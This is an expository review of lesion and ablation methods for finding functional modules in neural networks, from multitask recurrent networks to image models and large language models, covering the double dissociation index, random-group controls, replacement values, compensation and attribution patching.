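*L* = error(A) + error(B) + λ *R*(*Q*)

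where *R* is a term that keeps *Q* within the chosen family. This objective rewards each block for being sufficient for its task. It doesn't penalize block B for carrying information about task A as well, so a low error does not guarantee that a lesion will be selective.

The search began with the units ordered by FTV, with one end in block A and the other in block B. The search for a linear map started from the best rotation. Training sometimes made the separation worse, so the researchers scored it every 100 rounds with a rough measure of how much lesions would selectively reduce accuracy. They kept the version with the highest score.

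They then lesioned a block while the network performed new trials, 500 for each task. At every time step they:

1. computed *Q r* from the current activities,
2. set the chosen block to zero,
3. used the inverse of *Q* to turn the result back into activities of units, and
4. let the network continue from there.

Removing the block only once might have let the recurrent connections rebuild the missing pattern from the rest of the activity. When *Q* only reorders the units, the procedure is equivalent to silencing a set of them.

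### The double dissociation index

Saha and colleagues summarize the two lesions in a double dissociation index (DDI). Let *d*(A, B) be the drop in accuracy on task B after a lesion of block A, with the other drops written in the same way. Then

DDI = max{ min[ *d*(A, A), *d*(B, B) ] − max[ *d*(A, B), *d*(B, A) ], 0 }

The index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, so a single weak or indiscriminate lesion gives a low score. An index of 0 can mean that neither lesion had any effect or that both damaged everything.

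The researchers' simplest experiment provides an example. They trained ten Tanh networks on a task from a 2013 study by Valerio Mante and colleagues, in which a context signal tells the network to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. These are the average accuracies with a linear map:

| Lesion | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion block | 50.8% | 83.6% |
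| Colour block | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining block | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gives 50% on this task, so a lesion that reduced the network to guessing would lower accuracy by only about 37 points. An index of 0.28 is therefore closer to complete separation than it may look. Lesioning the remaining block hurt both tasks about equally, so the two judgements also rely on some of the same units.

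In these networks, neither reordering the units nor applying a rotation gave an index much above zero, whatever the size of the blocks. Only the linear map gave a clearly higher index, which rose until each block had about 15 to 20 of the 256 dimensions and then levelled off. The activity for motion and colour therefore seems to lie in fairly small subspaces that are not at right angles to each other.

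A second test on the same networks shows that looking only at what activity predicts can be misleading. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for about three-quarters of the variance in its signal, and the two were almost perpendicular. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%, so the network did not depend on these directions even though they carried the information.

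### The Anti and DM 1 tasks

The main test used networks of 256 units trained on 11 of the original tasks. Saha and colleagues tried to separate Anti (responding away from a stimulus) from DM 1 (comparing two stimuli).

| How *Q* separates the tasks | DDI, Softplus | DDI, Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units chosen by FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Best reassignment of units found | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
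| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A random response on these tasks is correct one time in five, so an index of about 0.8 would mean that each lesion reduced performance on its own task to chance and spared the other task. The Softplus network comes close to this, and most of the separation is already present at the level of units.

In the Tanh network, silencing the units with the most extreme FTVs did so much collateral damage that the index was 0. Searching for a better set of units hardly helped, but a rotation raised the index to 0.37 and a linear map to 0.47. So in this network Anti and DM 1 rely on partly separate mechanisms, and no analysis of single units would have found this. This is the best evidence so far for what Driscoll and colleagues proposed.

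The results don't support the stronger idea that a Tanh network is a rotated Softplus network. If it were, the right rotation would undo the difference, as it would for the random rotations that Wang's group used as a baseline. The index should then reach at least 0.59, but it reached only 0.37. The further gain from the linear map suggests that some of the directions for the two tasks are not perpendicular, but even with that map the separation was weaker than in the Softplus network.

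Some of the gap could also come from the search failing to find the best map. Saha and colleagues say that the fitting is sensitive to choices such as block size and learning rate. Every rotation is a linear map, so the best linear map can't score lower than the best rotation. In the Softplus results, however, the linear index is slightly lower (0.70 against 0.73), so the search evidently missed the best map in at least one case.

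The index also covers only the two tasks in the pair, so it could be high for Anti and DM 1 even if performance on the other nine tasks were seriously impaired.

### Images and sentences

Saha and colleagues applied the same idea to networks for images and language, but with a different kind of test. For images, they tried to separate content (the scene) from style (its colours and textures). They redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 painting styles and trained *Q* to place pictures of the same scene close together in the content block and pictures in the same style close together in the style block. For language, they did the same with sentences that shared a meaning and sentences that shared a grammatical structure.

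The researchers tested the blocks by retrieval. Each test image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style, none of them from the training set. The style ratio is the average number of an image's 99 nearest neighbours in the style block that share its style, divided by the same average for the content block. The content ratio is defined the same way, with style and content swapped. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, the score is 0 if both blocks retrieve the right matches equally often and 1 if only the intended block does.

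| How *Q* separates the blocks | Swin-Base, style ratio | Swin-Base, content ratio | GPT-2 XL, grammar score | GPT-2 XL, meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

In both Swin-Base, an image network, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, choosing units barely separated the two kinds of information, while a rotation separated them fairly well. Most of the other image networks gave similar results, except for the ResNet family, in which even linear maps left the ratios close to 1.

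The blocks also matched recordings of people's brain activity in plausible ways. The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, and the content block better predicted activity in the higher areas that recognize objects. In the language areas, the meaning block predicted activity better than the grammar block.

None of this shows that the networks use the blocks separately. Retrieval measures which information a block contains, and the motion and colour experiment had already shown that a network can carry information in directions it doesn't need. Saha and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest, for example, removing the content block to see whether the network can no longer recognize objects but can still judge textures. They also point out that sentences with the same meaning often share words, which makes them easier to match. The high scores for linear maps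 call for some extra caution because a linear map can stretch the space. Stretching changes which points are nearest neighbours and can magnify faint differences. In one set of tests on Swin-Base, some of the maps had condition numbers around 10,000. Rotations can't stretch the space, so their lower scores are more trustworthy.

### Could the search create the separation it finds?

Because the researchers fit *Q* with labelled examples of both functions, a flexible enough map might separate the functions even if the network doesn't. Testing on new trials guards against a map that has merely memorized its training data, but it doesn't rule out one that relies on using the network in a way that never occurs in its normal operation.

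The most convincing control pairs DM 1 with Dly DM 1 and with Ctx DM 1, which should not separate from it because both include the comparison that DM 1 requires. Saha and colleagues tried linear maps with various block sizes and limits on the condition number and reported the best index for each pair. For DM 1 and Dly DM 1, the best index was only 0.05 with Softplus and 0.00 with Tanh, and the results for DM 1 and Ctx DM 1 were almost the same. The figures of 0.70 and 0.47 for Anti and DM 1 are also the best across settings, so they are probably a little optimistic, but choosing the best setting in the same way still gave indices near zero for the overlapping pairs. Similarly, in an experiment with images of digits, the method separated a digit's content from its style but could not separate its exact content from which digit it was.

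The other controls are weaker. In this experiment, the fitted maps for the ten motion and colour networks had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. The random maps show that a selective lesion is hard to find by luck. But a small block in a random orientation would contain little of the activity that either judgement needs, so almost any deliberate search should do better. Fitting to shuffled answers likewise does not steer the search towards directions that matter. This control shows that the method needs correct labels, but it does not show what index correct labels could produce in a network with no modules. The shuffled-label control in Swin-Base, where the ratios stayed near 1, has the same limitation.

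Saha and colleagues report no control with untrained networks. This matters little for the recurrent networks, because an untrained network can't do the tasks and so has no accuracy to lose. It matters more for retrieval, because an untrained image network still preserves much of the information in a picture, and a fitted map might separate content from style there too. Without that control, it is hard to say how much of the separation comes from what the networks learned.

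*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies maps that match parts of a network's activity to the steps of a proposed algorithm. To test a match, a researcher copies part of the activity from one input into the network's run on another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The paper proves that, if the map can be any invertible function, it can match any network to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. In the experiments, non-linear maps achieved a perfect match even with language models that had random weights, since the map itself can do the computation attributed to the network.

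Restricting the map to linear functions, as Saha and colleagues do, removes most of this freedom. Sutter and colleagues' linear maps came close to a perfect match only when the language model was fully trained, and they improved roughly in step with the model's performance. But they sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task. Test data that differs from the training data can help to reveal this. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, it failed. New trials with familiar kinds of stimuli, like those used for the recurrent networks, are an easier test.

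A linear map can also find a direction that affects the output although the network doesn't use it. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes this problem for activity copied from one run to another, and a small example shows that it can affect lesions too. Suppose unit 1 follows the input *x* but has no connection to the output, unit 2 always stays at 0, and unit 3 also follows *x*. The output is unit 3 plus twice unit 2, which equals *x*. Silencing unit 1 or unit 2 changes nothing. Removing the direction halfway between them, (1, 1, 0), changes the activity from (*x*, 0, *x*) to (*x*/2, −*x*/2, *x*), and the output becomes *x* − *x* = 0. The lesion abolishes the response although unit 3, which normally produces all of it, is intact.

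The study of copied activity also suggests dropping the part of the direction that has no effect on the output and checking whether the rest works as well on its own. In the example, only unit 2 would remain, and silencing it does nothing, so the direction would fail the check. Saha and colleagues do not report such a check, and a high index can't replace it, because two directions of this kind could still produce a double dissociation.

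How researchers choose a direction affects how likely this is. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, asked why copying a learned part of a language model's state often changes the output more than copying the whole state. They showed that the rest of the state must then be pushing the output back, and that training which rewards a larger effect picks out such parts. In the simplest case, the largest possible effect of a single direction, relative to that of the whole state, is approximately

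½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between the direction in which the state changes and the direction to which the output is most sensitive. At 80 degrees, close to the median in many of their tasks, the part can have more than three times the effect of the whole. Limiting the search to linear maps, or even to a single direction, does not prevent this.

Tanyel and Ayvaz studied copying, so their numbers don't carry over to lesions. The fitting objective used by Saha and colleagues is also less prone to bias in one respect, since it rewards a block for predicting the correct response rather than for changing what the network does. But Saha and colleagues then kept the version of each map that was expected to produce the largest selective drops in accuracy, which brings back some of the same bias.

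The search requires labelled examples of both functions, whatever the kind of map. Saha and colleagues could separate Anti from DM 1 because they had trials of each and knew the correct answers. For images and sentences, they had to construct pairs that differed in just one respect. Their method can only test whether two known functions are separable, so it can't reveal a function nobody has thought to look for. To test for a suspected concealed policy, a researcher would need inputs on which the network follows it.

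Other methods try to do without labels. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the whole activity space into subspaces using only the network's activity on ordinary data. These subspaces don't have to line up with units, and most were interpretable. But the paper lists as a limitation that the division is still too coarse. A subspace that a network uses only for one rare behaviour would be among the easiest to miss.

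## When does a lesion mislead?

A lesion experiment can lead a researcher to credit a group of units with a special role when silencing almost any group would have done similar damage, or to overlook a role the units do have because the damage was small. Either mistake can come from how the researcher chose the units, measured performance or replaced the silenced activity. Most of the evidence on these mistakes comes from networks that recognize images or produce text, where researchers usually call a lesion an ablation.

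### Selective units and necessary units

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, silenced units one at a time in networks that sort images into classes. In most of these networks, a "unit" was a whole feature map, which is a set of units that detect the same pattern at different places in the image. They measured selectivity with an index of the same form as the FTV, but with average activities instead of variances. The index is the difference between a unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and its average activity for all other classes, divided by the sum of the two averages.

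Silencing more selective units did not reliably do more damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units were, if anything, less important. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

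Within months, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied with *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, which measured the damage to each class separately. One of their networks sorted photographs into 365 kinds of places and had a unit that responded to beds. Silencing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and accuracy on bedrooms by 15%. Silencing a unit that responded to waterfalls halved the accuracy on waterfalls. Selectivity predicted overall damage poorly, as Morcos and colleagues had found, but predicted the damage to the worst-affected class well.

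With 365 classes, the worst-affected one will seem to lose a lot of accuracy partly by chance. But chance doesn't explain why the losses matched what the units responded to. The first experiment missed specialization because it averaged over all the classes, and an average over 20 tasks could hide the loss of one task in the same way.

Pooling units from different layers can also mislead. Suppose silencing two early-layer units with selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points, while silencing two late-layer units with selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 lowers it by 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, the more selective unit matters more, but across all four, more selective units seem to matter less. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, found a reversal of this kind in small ReLU networks, where selectivity predicted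 the damage within single layers but not across the whole network. Pooling can't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, who also looked at each layer of their image networks and found no relationship in the later ones.

Lesioning a trained network also can't show whether the network had to develop selective units. Leavitt and Morcos make this point in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020). They instead penalized selectivity during training, and report in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) that networks do not need to learn selectivity and sometimes do better without it. So one network may need its bed unit to recognize bedrooms, while another recognizes them equally well without one.

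### Lesion size and random groups

Larger lesions tend to do more damage, so the effect of silencing a 20-unit cluster is hard to interpret without knowing the effect of silencing 20 other units. Zhou and colleagues compared targeted lesions with random lesions of the same size. For the targeted lesions, they silenced units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a given class. Silencing five such units reduced accuracy on the class by about 28% on average, and silencing ten reduced it by more than 40%. Silencing the same number of random units made almost no difference.

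A search like this will also pick up some units whose removal looks damaging by chance. Choosing the units with one set of images or trials and measuring the final damage with another makes the comparison fair.

The number of random groups limits how strong the evidence can be. With 19 groups, a cluster that is no different from a random group will still do more damage than all of them one time in 20, so the *p*-value for a single cluster can't fall below 0.05.

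Random groups should match the cluster in activity and layer as well as size. Many units in a network may be nearly silent in every task, and lesioning them has little effect, so a cluster can seem important just because the random group contains more of these units. Layer matters because Morcos and colleagues found that lesions in early layers did more damage than lesions in later ones.

### Comparing clusters with random groups

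Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) applied this kind of control systematically in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They asked whether image networks that had not been trained to be modular contain groups of units that perform separate parts of the task.

They first turned each network into a graph with a node for every unit and a link between related units. In one version, the strength of a link was the absolute size of the connection weight. In the other, it was the squared rank correlation between the two units' activities. They then used spectral clustering, which looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. It approximately minimizes

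½ Σ *W*(*X*, rest) / vol(*X*)

where the sum runs over the groups *X*, *W*(*X*, rest) is the total strength of the links leaving the group, and vol(*X*) is the total strength of all the links its units have. Dividing by vol(*X*) discourages the method from cutting off single, weakly connected units. The researchers clustered each network both as a whole and one layer at a time, which made four partitions per network. They used 16 clusters for small and medium networks and 32 for large ones, and split any cluster that spanned several layers into one group per layer.

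For each group they measured two properties. Importance was the drop in accuracy after they set all the weights into and out of the group to zero. Coherence was a sign that the units worked on related features, and they measured it in three ways:

- how unevenly the lesion affected the classes, as the largest drop for any class minus the smallest;
- how strongly a single artificial image, optimized for the purpose, could excite the whole group;
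- how confidently the network assigned that image to one class.

Each cluster was compared with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. Its rank among the 20 is expressed as a fraction *p*, which is low if lesioning the cluster did more damage than lesioning most of the random groups. The Fisher statistic, one of two summaries of these comparisons, is the average of −log *p* over all the clusters in the network. It would be about 0.98 if the clusters were no different from random groups, and higher values mean that unusually many clusters rank near the top.

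The second summary is the effect measure 2*x*/(*x* + μ), where *x* is the group's value and μ is the average for its random groups. It equals 1 when *x* and μ are equal and 1.2 when *x* is 1.5 times μ.

These summaries can disagree. Suppose lesioning 6 of 20 groups does more damage than lesioning any of their random counterparts, and lesioning the other 14 does less than lesioning any of theirs. The 6 groups have *p* = 0.025 and the 14 have *p* = 0.975, so the Fisher statistic is about 1.12, which is above 0.98 even though most of the groups matter less than random ones.

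Something like this happened. The Fisher statistics for importance ranged from 1.10 to 2.54, so the clustering did find some unusually important groups. The effect measures were much less impressive:

| Network and images | Drop in accuracy | Unevenness across classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, digits | 0.88 to 1.12 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Small convolutional network, digits | 0.81 to 1.08 | 0.53 to 0.64 |
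| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 0.41 to 0.70 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 1.06 to 1.21 | 0.79 to 0.88 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.98 |

Of the 20 effect measures for accuracy, 13 were below 1 and only 5 were clearly above it, 4 of them in one network. In ResNet18, lesioning a cluster did slightly less damage on average than lesioning random units. Without the random groups for comparison, a researcher could have mistaken the damage from these lesions for evidence that the clusters had special roles.

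The results for classes went against specialization, because in every case in the table, silencing a cluster affected the classes more evenly, on average, than silencing random units. The artificial images gave better evidence of coherence, but again the effects were mostly small. The measure reached 1.33 and 1.38 for the CIFAR-10 networks clustered by activity, and lay between 0.87 and 1.10 in all other cases. Using the two high values as evidence is also a little circular, because units with correlated activity are likely to respond to the same image.

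Hod and colleagues had more success with a task that has obvious parts. They trained networks to look at pictures of two digits side by side and give the last digit of their sum. Nearly all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one side of the picture. Object recognition has no such obvious parts, so weak clusters there don't show that the method fails. Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to screen a network for groups of units to study further.

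### Where one cluster ends and the next begins

The effect of a lesion also depends on how the clustering algorithm groups the units. Suppose ten units each supply a tenth of the signal for one function, and the network responds correctly as long as it gets 40% of that signal. Silencing all ten abolishes the response. But if the algorithm splits them into two clusters of five, silencing either cluster leaves enough signal for a correct response, so the function seems to have no units of its own. If the algorithm instead merges the ten units with those for another function, lesioning the merged cluster impairs both functions, so they seem to share units.

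Hod and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with 8, 12 and 16 clusters. Their conclusions mostly held, but the size of the effects changed. For clusters based on weights across the whole network, the effect measure for accuracy fell from 0.91 with 8 clusters to 0.74 with 12 and 0.68 with 16. For clusters based on activity within layers, the measure fell from 1.05 to 0.99 to 0.96, so the typical group would have seemed slightly more important than chance in a study that used only 8 clusters and slightly less important in one that used 16.

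### A control lesion in navigation agents

Sometimes a researcher has a particular division of labour in mind and can choose units to test it. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, trained 20 networks to find a goal on a grid of 64 squares that changed on every trial. Each network could move by choosing a direction, such as "up", or by choosing an object on a neighbouring square. Choosing a direction is useful when the network has a rough estimate of the goal's location, and choosing an object is useful when it can identify a nearby landmark.

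Each agent had 100 recurrent units. Lan and colleagues measured how well each unit's activity predicted the network's preferences among the four directions and among the four objects. They labelled the ten units that best predicted directions "vector" units and the ten that best predicted objects "transition" units. As a control, they took the ten units that predicted both kinds of choice worst and called them "unspecialized". (A figure caption gives 20 units per group instead of ten.)

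They then set each group's activity to zero and counted the extra steps the agents needed. When the agents could choose only directions, silencing vector units did the most damage. When they could choose only objects, silencing transition units did the most, which makes the result a double dissociation. The lesions also changed which kind of move the agents preferred when both were available, and silencing vector units made them choose directions less often.

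The control lesion shows that silencing a group of this size doesn't always cripple an agent. But it is a weak control, because the researchers chose the units least connected with the agents' choices. Silencing random groups would have been a more useful comparison, because it would have shown how much damage to expect from losing a typical group. The double dissociation doesn't have this weakness, since the vector and transition units served as controls for each other.

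### Zero, the mean or activity from another input

Silencing a unit usually means setting its activity to zero. This removes both the part of the activity that varies with the input and any constant level that the rest of the network relies on.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case. A language model passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer for each token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark). In LLaMA2-7B, up to four of the roughly 40,000 numbers for a short sentence were very large. The largest averaged about 2,557, compared with about 0.2 for a typical number. Setting these four to zero at one layer cut average accuracy on five tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model could no longer predict text. Accuracy was 68.94% when the researchers instead set them to their average values.

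The model evidently needs these numbers, but only as constants. Their variation doesn't matter, even though it is large in absolute terms. The largest number had a standard deviation of 141 across texts, compared with about 0.3 for a typical number.

As a control, Sun and colleagues also set four ordinary activations to zero, and performance did not drop. But changing an activation from 0.2 to 0 disturbs the network far less than changing one from 2,557 to 0, so the control matches the number of lesions but not their strength. Replacing the large activations with their averages is more informative because it separates the two possible reasons for the collapse.

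The collapse does not happen in every model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Zeroing the huge values raised perplexity from 5.13 to almost 9,000 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4. Replacing the values with averages did not change perplexity in any of the three.

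Replacing a unit's activity with its mean can do more damage than zeroing it. Morcos and colleagues found this when they lesioned growing numbers of units in CIFAR-10 networks. A plausible reason is that many ReLU units are at 0 most of the time. For example, a unit that is at 0 for nine images in ten and at 10 for the tenth has a mean of 1, a value it never takes. Zeroing the unit changes the network's activity on a tenth of the images, while setting it to its mean changes the network's activity on all of them.

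In a multitask network, a researcher who lesions a unit by replacing its activity with its average also has to decide which trials to average over. Suppose a unit stays at 1 throughout task A, whatever the stimulus, and at 0 in the other 19 tasks. Its average in task A is 1, so replacing its activity in task A with that average changes nothing, even if the unit's activity is what makes the network perform task A. Its average over all 20 tasks is 0.05, which would nearly silence it in task A and slightly activate it in the others. Setting the activity to zero instead often leaves a Softplus or ReLU unit close to its resting level, but it puts a Tanh unit in the middle of its range.

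A third method is to copy in the unit's activity from another input. This guarantees a value that the unit really takes, but the result depends on which input the researcher picks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They gave language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. If a unit has activity *a* for one statement and *a*′ for its partner, then setting the activity to *v* corresponds to a dose of

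λ = (*v* − *m*) / *h*,  with *m* = (*a* + *a*′)/2 and *h* = (*a* − *a*′)/2

The dose is +1 if the unit keeps its normal activity, 0 if its activity is halfway between its values for the two statements, and −1 if it takes its value for the partner statement. Suppose a unit's activity is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false partner. Then *m* = 2 and *h* = 1, and setting the activity to zero gives a dose of −2. This pushes the model further toward "false" than the false statement does, instead of just removing the signal for "true". If the activities are 2.1 and 1.9, the dose is −20. Zeroing the same unit on every trial is therefore a different intervention each time, and sometimes an extreme one. Replacing the activity with its mean gives doses near 0 on average, but the dose can still be large for pairs with a small contrast.

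### Redundancy and compensation

If two units carry the same signal and either is enough for the response, silencing one has no effect. Amjad and colleagues expected such redundancy in their networks, which had many more units than needed, so they removed units cumulatively instead of one at a time. They also cite an earlier experiment in which silencing pairs of units often did more damage than the two single lesions added together.

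Dropout, a common technique, silences random units during training, so a network may learn to keep copies of important signals. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout still performed well when lesions removed no more than the fraction of units silenced in training. Beyond that fraction, the performance of networks that had memorized random labels fell quickly.

Language models seem to compensate even when trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed the output of one attention layer, which moves information between tokens, while a model recalled facts. Another layer's contribution to the answer then increased. These changes happen within a single run with fixed weights, whereas the monkeys in the LIP experiment took hundreds of trials to recover.

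Later work found several causes of this compensation. McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the right one of two names. Three attention heads (parts of an attention layer) copy the name to the output. When the researchers removed these, two later heads that normally suppress the predicted name suppressed it less, which accounted for 39% of the compensation. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for many individual heads on ordinary text, across models of different sizes and families. Removing a head still left a small but noticeable loss. They attributed part of the compensation to a final step that rescales the model's activity, because removing one contribution makes the others larger after rescaling. They attributed another part to a few neurons in late layers.

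Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent compensation after a lesion is not a reaction to damage. Suppose unit A adds 10 to the correct answer's score, and a later unit B always subtracts 0.4 times A's signal, so the total is 6. Silencing A removes both the 10 and the −4, and the score drops by 6. A researcher who sees B's contribution rise from −4 to 0 may conclude that B compensated for the loss of A, but B is following the same rule as before. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit like B a counterweight.

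They tested this on true and false statements in four language models, each from a different family. In each model, one or two neurons had a large influence on the verdict. Giving them their activity from the partner statement reduced the margin between the right and the wrong answer by 53 to 57%. (Simply removing their signal would presumably cost less, since this swap also puts in the opposite signal.) They then changed the dose in steps and measured the contribution *E* of each later unit to the verdict. If a unit switched on only in an emergency, *E* would stay flat and then jump. If it followed a fixed rule, the result would be a straight line:

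*E* = *E*₀ + γλ

Of 81 later units and directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at two other doses, depending on the model. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the effect in the units checked.

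This is good evidence that apparent backups can be counterweights, but it covers only true-or-false verdicts and units selected because their output weights involved words for truth or falsity. In the GPT-2 Small circuit for names, seven of the ten heads tested followed the straight-line rule and were counterweights. The other three may need another explanation.

Real backups and counterweights should respond differently to further lesions. If B is a backup, silencing it after A does additional damage. In the counterweight example, silencing B after A changes nothing, and silencing B alone raises the score from 6 to 10.

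### Necessity and sufficiency

A lesion tests whether a group of units is necessary, while silencing everything else tests whether the group is sufficient. The two tests can have opposite results. If units A and B each carry the whole signal, silencing A has no effect because B is sufficient on its own, even though A is too. If the response requires both units, silencing A abolishes it, even though A can't produce the response without B.

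A unit can be necessary for a task even if its activity alone doesn't help predict the correct answer. When the answer depends on whether a cue and a context match, a unit that carries only one of them may be useless for predicting the answer, but lesioning it can reduce the network to guessing. A test of selectivity for the answer would miss such a unit.

Pugavko et al. ran both tests on their spiking network. Hod et al. and Lan et al. only removed units, so their results concern whether those units are necessary.

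Keeping only one group is a much harsher intervention than removing one. The network can fail because the group has lost a constant signal from other units, such as the four numbers in LLaMA2-7B, even if the group performs all the task-specific computation. Holding the other units at their averages instead of at zero makes the test fairer. The averages should include trials of other tasks, because an average over the tested task alone can preserve some task-specific input from those units.

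### Controls for a sound lesion study

- Silence many random groups of the same size, from the same layer and with similar levels of activity.
- Report the damage to every task separately, and look for a double dissociation.
- Choose the units with one set of trials and measure the damage with another.
- Compare at least two replacement methods, and say which trials any averages come from.
- Silence groups in combination as well as one at a time, to look for backups and counterweights.
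- Test whether the group is sufficient as well as necessary.
- Repeat the analysis with different numbers of clusters and in several independently trained networks.

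## Do large models divide their units by task?

The networks that Wang's group lesioned had 256 recurrent units and a rule input that named the task. A large language model can have more than a million units, and it has to infer the task from its input text. Within a year of the 2017 preprint, researchers had applied task variance to somewhat larger networks. Researchers who study language models have mostly used other methods to select units, and their results depend heavily on the method.

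### Early steps beyond small recurrent networks

The network in *A Dataset and Architecture for Visual Reasoning with a Working Memory* receives an English instruction and a sequence of images, and answers with a word or by pointing to a place. It learned 44 tasks, which combine eight basic operations such as selecting an object or comparing two colours. The researchers computed task variances for the controller, the recurrent part that directs the network's attention, and again found clusters of units whose activity varied in different sets of tasks. They called this analysis preliminary. Because they didn't lesion the clusters, it shows which units respond during a task but not whether those units are necessary for it. They also left out each task in turn and trained ten networks on the other 43. The best network's accuracy on the missing task averaged 85.4%, compared with 26.7% for guessing,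 so the networks evidently reused parts of what they had learned.

*Decoding the Enigma* includes lesions of networks that learned ten working-memory tasks together. In an LSTM (a type of gated recurrent network) with 256 units, the units formed eight clusters based on their task variances. Lesioning one cluster did the most damage to two tasks that require memory for a series of patterns, and lesioning another did the most damage to detecting a change between two displays. However, the lesions cut only the clusters' connections to the outputs, so the lesioned units still influenced the rest of the network. The lesions therefore test which units the outputs directly depend on, but not which units the network needs to hold its memories. The clusters also appeared mostly in the smaller networks, which suggested that they might not appear in models thousands of times larger.

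Other researchers looked for specialization without using task variance. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognize both faces and objects. The networks separated into one subnetwork for faces and another for objects, although nothing in the design kept the two abilities apart.

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, examined weights instead of units. They kept a trained network's weights fixed and trained a mask for each task, which assigns every weight a 1 (keep) or a 0 (delete), to find the smallest set of weights that still performs the task. Comparing the masks for two tasks shows which weights the tasks share.

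### Attribution patching

People appear to use different brain networks for language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and logic), predicting how physical objects behave, and thinking about other minds. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models divide their units in the same way.

They counted as units the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers in a transformer. Their models had between 1.3 and 2.5 million of these, far too many to lesion one at a time for every prompt. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these lesions at once:

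1. Write two prompts that differ in one detail, so that different answers are correct. For example, the original might be "86 + 15 =" and the alternative "86 + 16 =".
2. Run the model on both prompts. Record each unit's activity at the last token before the answer, *z* for the original prompt and *z*′ for the alternative.
3. Measure how strongly the model prefers the original's answer to the alternative's. Then compute *g*, the rate at which this preference changes as the unit's activity changes. One backward pass through the model gives *g* for every unit.
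4. Multiply the unit's change in activity by *g*, which gives its attribution, (*z* − *z*′) *g*.
5. Add up each unit's attributions over all the pairs for a task, and rank the units.

A high attribution requires both a response to the difference between the prompts and an influence on the answer. Three invented units show how this differs from task variance:

| Unit | *z* | *z*′ | *g* | Attribution | Variance across the two prompts |
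|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Q | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.01 |
| R | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Task variance ranks unit P first, although the answer doesn't depend on it. Attribution ranks Q first, because its small change in activity affects the answer. Both measures miss R, whose activity is the same for both prompts, even though the answer is very sensitive to it.

Task variance also requires less prior knowledge, because a researcher can compute it from a range of inputs without knowing the correct answers. Attribution patching requires two particular answers and pairs of prompts that switch the model from one to the other. Like the search for subspaces, it can therefore find units only for a behaviour that the researcher already knows about.

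Attributions are estimates, because the calculation assumes that the preference changes in proportion to the unit's activity. Suppose a unit raises the preference by the amount of its activity, up to a maximum of 1, and its activity is 3 for the original prompt and 0 for the alternative. Replacing the 3 with 0 would reduce the preference by 1. But a small change from 3 has no effect, so *g* computed there is 0, and so is the attribution.

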